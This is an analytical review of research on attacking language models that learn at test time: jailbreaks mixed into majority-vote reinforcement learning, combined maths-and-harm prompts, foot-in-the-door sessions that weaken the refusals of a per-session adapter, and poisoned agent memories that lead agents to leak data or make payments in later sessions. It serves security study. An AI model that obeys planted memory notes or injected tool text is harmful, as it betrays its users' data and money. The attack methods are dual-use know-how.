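The attacks on single requests worked best when the attacker wrote part of the answer that the model trained on. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the attacker can write only the questions. But TTRL experiments don't reset the weights after each question, so a harmful question can still change the model's later answers.

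Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *TTRL* to improve models on problems without an answer key. For each question, the model writes 64 answers. A program extracts the final result from each, and the most common result becomes the label. The system then rewards 32 of the answers, giving 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest, and updates the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%.

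Most of the rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, so most didn't match the wrong label and correctly received a reward of zero. Scattered answers also matter for harmful requests.

### What the vote strengthens

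Suppose a model gives five answers to a harmful request, four refusals and one that complies. Refusal is the majority answer, so it becomes the label, and each refusal gets a reward of 1 while the compliant answer gets 0. The usual update rule, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward (0.8) and divides by its standard deviation (0.4). Each refusal then scores +0.5 and the compliant answer scores −2, so the update makes refusing more likely. If the model had complied four times out of five, the update would have made refusing less likely. If all five answers agree, every score is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model.

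More votes make the outcome more certain. The table gives the chance that refusal wins, assuming every reply counts as one of two answers, refusal or compliance.

| Chance that one answer refuses | Refusal wins with 5 votes | Refusal wins with 63 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 68% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% | nearly 0% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for questions with two possible answers. The chance that the sample's majority answer differs from the model's real preference shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows, but adding votes cannot correct a wrong preference.

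The same effect occurs in mathematics without an attacker. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, followed individual problems through TTRL on three models. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and became more reliable on them. They got worse on another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On the problems in one benchmark that Llama 3.2 3B ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. The models rarely recovered on problems where they had got worse. Average scores did not reveal these losses because gains on the problems the models could already solve outweighed them.

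Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens existing abilities. Zuo and colleagues are more optimistic because in one of their runs, the average answer after training beat the original model's majority vote by more than 20 points. Neither study included harmful requests.

### Jailbreaks among mathematics problems

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), Khattar, Rashid and colleagues added harmful requests to the stream. These were jailbreaks sent as ordinary requests, not instructions hidden in other content, though the paper uses the term "prompt injection" for them. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

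The math problems came from AMC, a set of 83 competition problems. About 50 prompts were added, equal to 60% of the AMC set and 38% of the mixed stream. The standard run had 250 training steps of eight prompts each, so each problem appeared about 24 times. The added prompts came from JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak, or a set of "Llama artifacts" that other researchers had tuned to jailbreak Llama 3 8B. Khattar and colleagues measured ASR on held-out prompts from the same collection, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

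In a further experiment they added 50 harmless instruction-following prompts instead and measured ASR on JailbreakV-28k. The table shows ASR before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k added | WildJailbreak added | Llama artifacts added | Harmless prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 22% → 25% |
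| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 9% → 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

Adding jailbreaks made the models safer in 13 of 15 cases, an effect Khattar and colleagues call safety amplification. The opposite, harmfulness amplification, appeared once, when Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 82% to 94% on the Llama artifacts.

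Some of these changes are too small to trust because the untrained models' scores varied. The untrained Llama 3.2 1B scored 6% on WildJailbreak in this experiment and 20% in another, and the untrained Qwen2.5 1.5B scored between 76% and 82% on the Llama artifacts. The one harmful case is therefore a modest change from an uncertain baseline. The falls of 34 to 74 points on the Qwen models are much harder to explain as noise.

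In the comparison run, training on mathematics alone mostly changed ASR by only a few points. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers maintained or improved safety on five benchmarks. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 5% after training on mathematics alone. It fell only to 16% when the stream also contained WildJailbreak prompts, so the 19-point drop in the table can't be attributed to the added jailbreaks.

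### Why refusals win more often

Khattar and colleagues' general explanation is that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour dominates. The result for Qwen2.5 0.5B on the Llama artifacts doesn't fit it. The model complied with 74% of those prompts before training, so compliance dominated, but its ASR fell to zero.

The way the system extracts labels is a better explanation. In their set-up, the label is the final token of each answer. Refusals tend to end with the same stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Khattar and colleagues use this to explain why refusals were strengthened more than harmful answers, but it could also let a minority of refusals win the vote. Suppose 17 of 64 answers refuse and share one ending, while the other 47 comply and no ending occurs more than ten times among them. The refusals would win with about a quarter of the votes, and all 47 harmful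 answers would receive zero reward, as scattered wrong answers do in mathematics. Confirming that this happened would require vote counts for individual prompts.

If this is right, much of the safety gain depends on a programming detail. A system that compared answers by meaning would count the 47 harmful answers as agreeing, and compliance would win the vote. *CoRE* (2026), which studies other ways of combining answers, similarly argues that in mathematics, the rule for turning a group of answers into a label determines what the model can learn.

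Khattar and colleagues also tried a rule that gives an empty label to any answer without a number. In preliminary runs on Qwen2.5 1.5B, safety amplification was stronger, and it grew as they raised the share of jailbreaks from 5% to 60%. The trend didn't hold for every model and jailbreak collection. The rule should give a refusal and a harmful answer the same label unless the harmful answer contains a number, as a list of numbered steps would.

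### Harmless prompts and lost mathematics

With harmless instruction-following prompts in the stream, ASR rose on all five models, by 16 points on Llama 3.2 3B and by 2 on Llama 3 8B. This result is more worrying for operators, because an ordinary mix of user requests could have the same effect without an attacker.

Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to follow harmful ones. Earlier work on fine-tuning found a similar side effect. But the reward here measured whether answers ended alike, and it's unclear why that would teach a model to follow instructions better. Training only on mathematics didn't raise ASR on the same test, so the updates alone don't explain the rise. Something about open-ended prompts seems to matter, but these experiments don't isolate it.

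Mathematics scores fell whether the added prompts were harmful or harmless, a loss that Khattar and colleagues call a "reasoning tax". The table gives AMC accuracy.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL on mathematics only | + JailbreakV-28k | + WildJailbreak | + Llama artifacts | + harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
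| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The Qwen models kept some of the benefit of TTRL in every case. The Llama models usually lost all of it, and Llama 3.2 3B always finished below its score before TTRL. Khattar and colleagues found in the training logs that models had begun to reuse stock text regardless of the problem. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, often called a problem a classic and gave the answer 0.

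Part of the drop in score may come from less training on each problem. The mixed runs had 350 steps to make up for the extra prompts, but that gives about 21 passes over each problem instead of 24. An earlier workshop version under the same title, by Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), used 250 steps for all runs. In that version, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 29.6% with JailbreakV-28k prompts in the stream, compared with 35.0% in the 350-step run. With WildJailbreak prompts, the 350-step run scored lower, at 32.3% compared with 35.5%, so differences of a few points between runs probably mean little. However, less training on each problem can't explain a score of zero.

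Llama 3 8B is also an odd case because its untrained score was less than a third of the 3B model's, even though Zuo and colleagues measured 23.3% on AMC for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The set-up may not have suited the model, so its results need more caution than the others.

### Tying a harmful request to a mathematics question

An attacker who understands the vote can mount a stronger attack than adding plain jailbreaks. Khattar and colleagues built prompts that each contained a harmful request and a mathematics question and asked for answers to both. The system takes its label from the end of the reply, where the answer to the mathematics question appears.

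Suppose the model writes eight replies to such a prompt. Three refuse the whole prompt, and five answer both parts, four of them with the same number. That number becomes the label. The four replies that contain it earn a reward, and the update makes everything in them more likely, including the harmful text. The three refusals earn nothing. The vote penalises refusing the whole prompt but doesn't favour harmful text as such, because a reply that declined the harmful part and gave the same number would earn the same reward.

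Here the attacker supplied the entire training stream, a much stronger position than adding 50 prompts to someone else's stream. The ASR of Llama 3 8B on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%, although the combined prompts used requests from the Llama artifacts. The model had therefore become generally more compliant, beyond the kind of jailbreak it trained on. Its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. In the workshop version, Khattar and colleagues report that the ASR of Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 23% to nearly 35%, while its AMC accuracy ended at 19.1%, below the untrained model's 24.0%.

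Exchanging the two sources of harmful requests made the attack less effective. With combined prompts made from the Llama artifacts, the ASR of Qwen2.5 1.5B on JailbreakV-28k did not rise, though its performance on mathematics stopped improving. With prompts made from JailbreakV-28k, the ASR of Llama 3 8B rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its starting level. The models' initial compliance doesn't explain this, because both complied with more than three-quarters of the Llama artifacts before training, but only Llama became much more harmful after training on them. An attacker would probably need to test several kinds of request on a copy of the model first.

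### A filter for answers that aren't numbers

Khattar and colleagues tried a simple defence, intended to let the model learn only from mathematics, that gives no reward when the winning label is not a number. When they tested it on Qwen2.5 0.5B with plain JailbreakV-28k prompts in the stream, the attack success rate stayed about the same and the model kept its gains in mathematics. The filter also removed the safety amplification, because refusals no longer earned rewards.

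The filter failed on both Qwen models when the stream consisted of combined prompts. Replies to these prompts end in a number, so they pass the filter with the harmful text still attached. Checking only the label can't detect that text, because the label is a correct or at least plausible answer to a real question. The operator would have to examine the whole reply before training on it, for instance with a safety classifier that withholds the reward from harmful text. Khattar and colleagues did not test this defense, and an attacker would then try to write prompts whose replies fool the classifier.

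Several other groups have since tried to make the vote more reliable in mathematics. Yu, He and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that most wrong rewards come from answers with a moderate share of the votes, and that scoring each answer relative to its group can amplify the error. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates on prompts where the vote is split. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool so that a popular wrong answer doesn't gain votes from round to round. Lin and colleagues sometimes skip updates on prompts where the vote was contested and then settled. This is one of three measures that together cut the share of problems that got worse on Llama 3.2 3B from 60.2% to 28.0%.

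These methods would probably do little against combined prompts. If most replies answer both parts and agree on the number, the vote is decisive and the number may well be correct, so neither measuring disagreement nor checking the number with a calculator would reveal a problem. Skipping updates after a contested vote has settled might slow the change, but Lin and colleagues tested this only on mathematics.

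No one appears to have repeated Khattar and colleagues' experiment on larger models or on a task other than competition mathematics. The nearest later safety study, *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested temporary updates to open-weight models, without a majority vote. A larger model may refuse more consistently, leaving the vote little to change, but it may also be better at answering both parts of a combined prompt. The label rule would be the first thing to vary, since changing how the program reads the end of an answer may be enough to turn safety amplification into harmfulness amplification.

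## A chat adapter that keeps learning for a whole session

Test-time reinforcement learning trains one set of weights on everyone's questions, so one person's prompts can change the answers other people get. A chat service can avoid this by giving each conversation its own adapter and deleting it when the conversation ends. These session-persistent updates protect other users, but each message can still change how the model answers the next one. Feng and colleagues built such a service and showed that a user can weaken its refusals by choosing what to type.

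### Why a developer would want one

Agents often lose their way in long tasks, searching the same place twice or repeating a command that failed. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an adapter that trained every five steps on recent text from the task, and reset it when the task ended. On simulated household tasks, the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 50.7% to 55.7%. On software repairs, the largest gain was 4.9 percentage points. The method gives less weight to phrases the adapter has already trained on. Without this, agents that got stuck kept training on their repeated failures, and the results were inconsistent.

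Other systems learn from the user. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a user's feedback during a conversation as a reward and updates a small part of the model. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updates a model's weights behind an ordinary chat interface and stores past interactions so that the system can train on them more than once. The system could therefore also train on a hostile interaction several times.

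It is less clear how much the weight updates add to what a model can learn from its context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks. Keeping earlier attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, but adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%. On an adversarial task, however, Fallah and colleagues found that weight updates carried over better to later scenarios than context did.

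### The update after each message

The service that Feng and colleagues attacked uses the update rule from TLM, a method that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* to adapt a model to a specialised subject. Hu and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B provides part of the evidence that training on a question also makes its answer more likely. The gradients for the question and the answer had a non-negative inner product in 98.75% of 400 batches.

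Learning at test time can usefully improve a model's answers. On geography questions, the overlap between Llama 3 8B's answers and the reference answers rose from 0.245 to 0.321 when the model trained on all the questions before answering, and to 0.279 when it answered while it learned.

After answering a message, the service works out how much to learn from it:

s = average loss of the message under the current adapter

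w = 0.1 × e^(s − τ) if s is above the threshold τ, otherwise 0

training loss = w × average loss of the words the user typed

The system then takes one optimizer step on the training loss. It feeds the message to the model alone, without the earlier conversation.

When τ is 0, a message with a score of 3 gets a weight of about 2.0, and one with a score of 4 gets about 5.5. When τ is 3, the value Hu and colleagues chose, the service skips the first message and gives the second a weight of 0.27. Feng and colleagues set τ to 0 in most experiments, but raising it to 3 changed their success rates by at most four points on any model.

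The optimizer probably explains why the threshold mattered so little. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a factor that multiplies every gradient in the session cancels out. Raising τ from 0 to 3 divides all the weights by about 20, except those of the few skipped messages, but the steps stay almost the same size. The extra weight on poorly predicted text can only make one message count more than others in the same session, so an attacker gains less from unusual wording than the formula suggests.

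The attacked service also updates more often than the original TLM and uses a larger adapter. Hu and colleagues used a rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each attention layer and, in their online test, updated it once every 100 questions. A twelve-message conversation would end before the first update. Feng and colleagues updated after every message, used a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers, and scaled its output by 256/√16, or 64. They did not measure whether these settings give ordinary users better answers, so it's uncertain whether an operator would choose them.

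### An attacker who only sends messages

The attacker is again the user, who can send messages and read the replies. The attacker knows that the service adapts during a session but can't see the adapter, the update rule or its settings. The attack has to fit into one session of twelve messages. The last message contains the harmful request, and the service answers it without having trained on it.

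The messages follow a pattern from *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), named after the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The first message is harmless, and each later one moves a little closer to the harmful request while staying on its subject. A separate language model wrote one such sequence for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench before testing began.

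The original version of this attack, run against models with fixed weights, succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench requests on average across seven models, and on 92% with Llama 3.1 8B. That version adjusts its messages when the model refuses. Feng and colleagues removed this step so that the updating model and the frozen control would receive identical messages. This makes the comparison clean but the baseline weak, since their frozen Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 15% of the final requests. The two studies also used different judges and allowed different numbers of attempts. The experiment therefore measures how much updates add to a fixed script, but doesn't show how much they would help an attacker whose prompts already succeed nine times in ten.

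### Results against the frozen control

Feng and colleagues ran each sequence twice on four open-weight models, once with updates after the first eleven messages and once without. The user's messages were the same in both sessions, but the model's replies could differ.

A judge model scored the final reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 200 replies from sessions with and without updates. The judge's labels matched theirs on 192, and all eight errors were harmless replies marked as harmful. This reduces the worry that the judge misclassifies text from updated models. The 96% agreement is slightly inflated because the researchers chose this judge from thirteen for having the highest agreement on the same 200 replies.

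The table gives results for the frozen control and then for the updating service. ASR comes from a single reply in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The other two columns use ten randomly sampled replies to the final request.

| Model | ASR | Average of ten samples | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 50.9% → 68.6% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 47.8% → 62.8% | 69% → 85% |
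| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 14.3% → 27.6% | 20% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 14.1% → 22.2% | 19% → 43% |

On average, updates raised ASR by 13 points and ASR@10 by 22.25 points. Each percentage point in the ASR and ASR@10 columns is one request, and the researchers ran each session once per condition. Gemma's 10-point rise in ASR would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but all twelve figures in the table went up.

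The frozen Llama model gave 143 harmful replies in 1,000 samples, all on 20 of the 100 requests, and complied about seven times in ten on those. With updates, it gave 276 harmful replies across 51 requests, complying between five and six times in ten on those. The updates seem to have made the model sometimes comply with many requests it had consistently refused. An attacker who can ask several times gains more from this than one who gets a single reply.

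In one matched pair from Qwen3-8B, the final message was a request for a series of posts claiming to prove that global warming is a hoax. The frozen model declined and offered a balanced discussion instead, which the judge scored 2. The updating model wrote the posts with a note that they weren't meant to be accurate, and the judge scored its response 8.

### Changing the training text

Feng and colleagues also ran the control that *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* lacked, training on harmless text to see whether any disturbance to the weights would have the same effect. The model received and answered the original attack messages, but after each reply the service trained on a different text that never appeared in the conversation. They tried three replacements:

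- harmless queries on the same topic, about as long as the originals,
- messages from the attack sequence for a harmful request in another category,
- harmless instructions on unrelated topics.

The table gives ASR@10.

| Training text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen control) | 67% | 69% | 20% | 19% | 44% |
| The attack messages | 85% | 85% | 51% | 43% | 66% |
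| Harmless, same topic | 64% | 66% | 30% | 14% | 44% |
| Harmful, other topic | 72% | 74% | 26% | 21% | 48% |
| Harmless, other topic | 67% | 58% | 21% | 28% | 44% |

Training on harmless text left the average the same as without updates. Training on harmful messages about other topics raised it by about 4.5 points, a fifth of the rise from the attack messages. Individual results moved by up to 11 points in either direction, a rough measure of how much they vary for reasons unrelated to the attack. The attack therefore depends on text that is both harmful and close to the final request, as the inner-product argument in the first section predicts.

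This control doesn't show which aspect of closeness matters. The last few attack messages resemble the final request in wording as well as topic, so the model may only be learning the vocabulary it needs for the answer. Closeness alone isn't enough either, because repeating the final request at every turn, the control described earlier, barely changed three of the four models. But those conversations were probably full of refusals, which could have mattered more than any change to the weights.

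### Message order and less explicit sequences

Feng and colleagues also rearranged the first eleven messages. The table gives ASR@10 averaged over the four models.

| Order of the first eleven messages | Frozen control | With updates | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (gradual escalation) | 44% | 66% | 22 |
| Random | 27% | 46% | 19 |
| Reversed | 18% | 27% | 9 |

Shuffling the messages weakened the attack mainly by making the conversation less persuasive, as the drop in the frozen control shows. The weight updates added nearly as much as before, so their effect depends less on gradual escalation than the conversation's does. Reversing the order cut the updates' contribution by more than half, possibly because the last training steps before the final request then used the least harmful messages.

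Two other multi-turn jailbreaks avoid explicit harm until the final message. One builds an analogy in harmless subjects and applies it to a harmful one at the end. The other asks innocent-looking questions about a person or thing connected with the harmful request. Updates did not consistently strengthen either attack. ASR@10 changed by between −16 and +4 points with the analogy attack, depending on the model, and no measure changed by more than 2.5 points with the indirect questions. These sequences had four updates instead of eleven, so the difference may come partly from the amount of training.

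The analogy attack reached an ASR@10 of 49% on Llama-3.1-8B with no updates, compared with 51% for the escalating messages with updates. On Gemma, it reached 64% with fixed weights, compared with 43% for the poisoned session. An attacker could therefore do about as well or better against these models without weight updates. Updates matter more to an operator who has already trained the model to resist such conversations and assumes that the resistance will last through the session.

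### Separating the conversation from the weights

In an updating session, training can affect the final answer by changing the weights that generate it and by having changed the earlier replies, which the model rereads as context. Feng and colleagues separated these effects on Qwen3-8B, with τ at 3, by combining the conversation from one session with the adapter from another. They also sent the final request without any preceding conversation. Each cell gives ASR and then ASR@10.

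| Conversation the model sees | Adapter before any updates | Adapter after the session's updates |
|---|---|---|
| From the frozen session | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the updating session | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

The no-history row is the clearest evidence that the updates themselves weakened the model's refusals. Both of its cells come from the same request with nothing else in the context, so only the adapter can account for the rise in ASR@10 from 5% to 35%.

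Most of the increase in ASR@10 comes from the conversation. Adding the frozen session's conversation raises ASR@10 from 5% to 67% without any training, and turning updates on adds another 18 points. Swapping in only the updating session's conversation adds 13 of those points, and swapping in only its adapter adds 4. When success is measured on the single most likely reply, the conversation alone adds 1 point, the adapter alone adds 7, and the two together add 14. With only 100 requests, neither split is precise, but both measures are highest when the conversation and the adapter come from the updating session.

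The table also shows that resetting the weights during a session is only a partial remedy. If the operator deleted the adapter just before the final request but kept the conversation, ASR@10 would still be 80%. If the operator cleared the conversation but kept the adapter, it would be 35%. It would return to 5% only if both were gone. The second situation could arise on its own in a long session, because old messages eventually drop out of the context window while the adapter retains what it learned from them. Systems that use weight updates as long-term memory are designed to retain information this way.

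Feng and colleagues also tested each session's adapter, without any conversation, on the final requests from the 99 other sequences. ASR was 2.1%, compared with 8% on the session's own request and 1% with no updates. The adapter's effect was mostly specific to what the attacker had been writing about. The few-shot updates for single requests carried over to other categories of harm, probably because their training text included the opening words of agreeing answers. In these sessions, the model trained only on requests, so it had less chance to learn a general habit of agreeing.

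A service that also trained on its own replies might lose this protection, because once the model had complied with one mildly harmful message, its reply would become a training example of compliance. Wang and colleagues found that training on an agent's own output was useful, which gives developers a reason to build such systems, but their experiments did not measure safety.

### Strangers' text, other sessions and larger models

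The service in these experiments has no web pages, files or tool results to learn from. One version of the agent system in *No Time Like the Present* trains on what the environment returns, and in a browsing agent that would include text written by strangers. Because the effect is narrow, an attack through such text would be harder, since a page's author would have to guess what the user will ask about later. The author might still do better than a random guess, because people tend to ask about the pages they have open.

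The adapter disappears when the session ends, so the results don't show what would happen to other users if a service kept it. The 2.1% figure suggests that one poisoned session would do little harm on unrelated requests, but it comes from only one model and eleven updates.

The four models are also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Larger models mostly resisted prompt-only updates for single requests, and they might resist session-long updates too. But eleven steps in a consistent direction might succeed even though a few steps mostly did not. The attack sequences are at least easy to detect, because the text used for the updates is openly harmful. A screening model flagged all 100 sequences before the final message.

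## Poisoned memories in language-model agents

Deleting an adapter at the end of a session also removes any harmful changes it learned. But many agents carry information between sessions without changing any weights, by saving text notes and reading them again. Hostile text in those notes can affect sessions weeks later. This is the established case of injection that outlasts its session, and it provides a standard for judging weight updates that an operator keeps.

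### From a tool's output to a later action

An agent's memory works in four steps: write, store, retrieve and act. When a session ends, a language model usually summarises it or extracts facts from it, so the note rarely repeats the original word for word, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. The system stores the note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new request arrives, the system computes the request's embedding q, compares it with the embedding v of every note, and retrieves the k notes with the highest cosine similarity:

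similarity = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

It then places those notes in the context ahead of the request, and the agent acts on all of it.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted. The similarity score doesn't depend on who wrote a note, so a planted note can outrank an honest one by copying the wording of the request. For example, if the request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and an honest note has (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.96, while the planted note scores close to 1.

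*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that misstates the user's preferences and asks for outgoing invoices to go to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the request as a preference might leak every later invoice, long after the e-mail has left its context.

### Early demonstrations on ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and most paid accounts that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). ChatGPT saved notes by calling a tool, so any text that could trigger the tool could write to its memory. Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in May 2024. He used untrusted content such as e-mails, blog posts or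 documents to make ChatGPT remember that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat, and later conversations drew on those notes.

That September he published a more serious version for the macOS app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a planted note that made ChatGPT send out everything the user typed and everything it answered, in the current chat and future ones. OpenAI blocked the route by which the data left the app, but the fix did not stop untrusted content from creating notes, according to Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*.

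By 2026 companies were using the technique for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 organisations that tried to make assistants remember a company or website as a trusted source. Many sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, according to Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026). These counts don't measure how many assistants saved the note. Criminal use seems to be rarer. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the demonstrations still come mainly from researchers.

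### False notes that spoil answers

*ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) measured how planted notes damage answers to questions about past conversations. It tested two open-source memory systems: Mem0, which extracts short facts into a flat list, and A-MEM, which writes structured notes and links them. Three models with 3 to 27 billion parameters answered questions from LoCoMo, a collection of long, multi-session conversations.

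The attacker can only send ordinary messages and never sees the model or the stored notes. In one version, the attacker has read the past conversations and sends altered copies of them. In the other, the attacker knows a question in advance and plants one or two notes with a false answer. Unless several people share one memory, both versions assume a lot about the attacker, who must be able to type into someone else's assistant and know either that person's past chats or a question they will ask.

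Piehl and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer. With Llama 3.2 3B, a single kind of altered note lowered F1 by 38% to 73% on Mem0 and by 6% to 27% on A-MEM. Combining several kinds lowered it by up to 88% on Mem0. Across all three models and both systems, one false answer per question lowered F1 by 40% to 52%, and two lowered it by 47% to 62%.

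Retrieval offered almost no protection on Mem0, where at least one planted note was among the ten retrieved for 98% to nearly 100% of questions. Piehl and colleagues give no such rates for A-MEM, so its resistance to altered notes could come from retrieval or from how the model handles the notes it retrieves. They suggest, without testing either explanation, that A-MEM's structure dilutes the effect of a bad note, and that Mem0, which lets a language model update and delete old notes, may discard correct ones.

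Some of the damage has little to do with what the notes claim, since notes with the original words in random order still cut F1 on Mem0 by 38%. Mem0 passes on only a fixed number of notes, so useless ones probably push out useful ones. The shuffled notes are a control, much like the harmless training texts in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

### Notes that wait for a trigger

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemVenom*, attacked agents that browse websites from screenshots and keep a linked memory of text and images. The experiments assume that the attacker can add a few entries to that memory before the agent goes into use, which could happen if an operator builds the memory from web data or buys it from a third party. One entry matches a visual mark that the attacker can place on a web page, one holds the hostile goal, and one pushes the agent to favour recalled content over the user's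 request.

They tested three agent frameworks with four models (GPT-5.4 and three from the Qwen3-VL family) and four kinds of goal, such as unauthorised payments and leaks of private data. In 47 of the 48 combinations, agents that saw the mark recalled the planted entries more than 90% of the time. The attack failed most often at the next step, where agents pursued the attacker's goal in 29% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination. In one framework, GPT-5.4 did so in 29% of cases when the goal was a payment and in 93% when it was a leak of private data.

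The agents rarely recalled the planted entries when the mark was not on the page. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves ordinary work mostly intact, but their evidence is weak. One framework completed only 12% to 18% of its ordinary tasks before any poisoning. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 17 tasks, where one task changes the score by about six percentage points.

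### One tool result, followed through later sessions

Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who acts only once, by adding hostile text to the result of one tool call in the first session. The agent then does ordinary office, travel, banking and chat tasks, each in a fresh context that includes whatever its memory system retrieves. The main test used 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. The attacker's goals were small, easily checked actions, such as sending a specified message or transferring $10.

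Each hostile text had a plain version and a version that another model had refined using a description of the memory system and practice runs in a separate environment. The table gives results for five memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Each cell shows the result for the plain version, then the refined one.

| Memory system | Stored after the first session | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
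|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For Letta with refined text, 72% × 64% gives 46%.

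The attack often failed at the storage step only on Mem0, whose fact extraction sometimes dropped the hostile text. Retrieval was the main obstacle on Graphiti, which keeps the full text of each session but returns only short facts about how things are related. On the other four, the attack most often failed because the agent retrieved the note but didn't act on it, at least with the plain text. The Digital Trends article *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* reports a similar gap for another attack, GhostWriter, in which agents stored about 98% of the planted notes and later acted on about 60%.

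In the session where the agent first read them, the refined texts succeeded in 4% to 26% of runs, depending on the memory system. The share of later tasks affected was higher on all five systems, so a test for prompt injection that ends with the first session would have understated the risk.

The agent model also mattered. With GLM-5.3-Flash and Letta, the same refined texts appeared in every later task, but the agent obeyed them in only 15% of those tasks. The attackers had refined the texts on Luna, which may explain part of the difference.

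When a sequence mixed different kinds of work, the attack affected 11% to 38% of later tasks in the area it was written for and at most 6% of the others. Most systems still retrieved the hostile note fairly often for unrelated tasks, but the agent was much less likely to follow it. When the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the attack affected only 0% to 5% of later tasks, though on Memora 45% of sequences still had at least one affected task.

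### Repairs and what they cost

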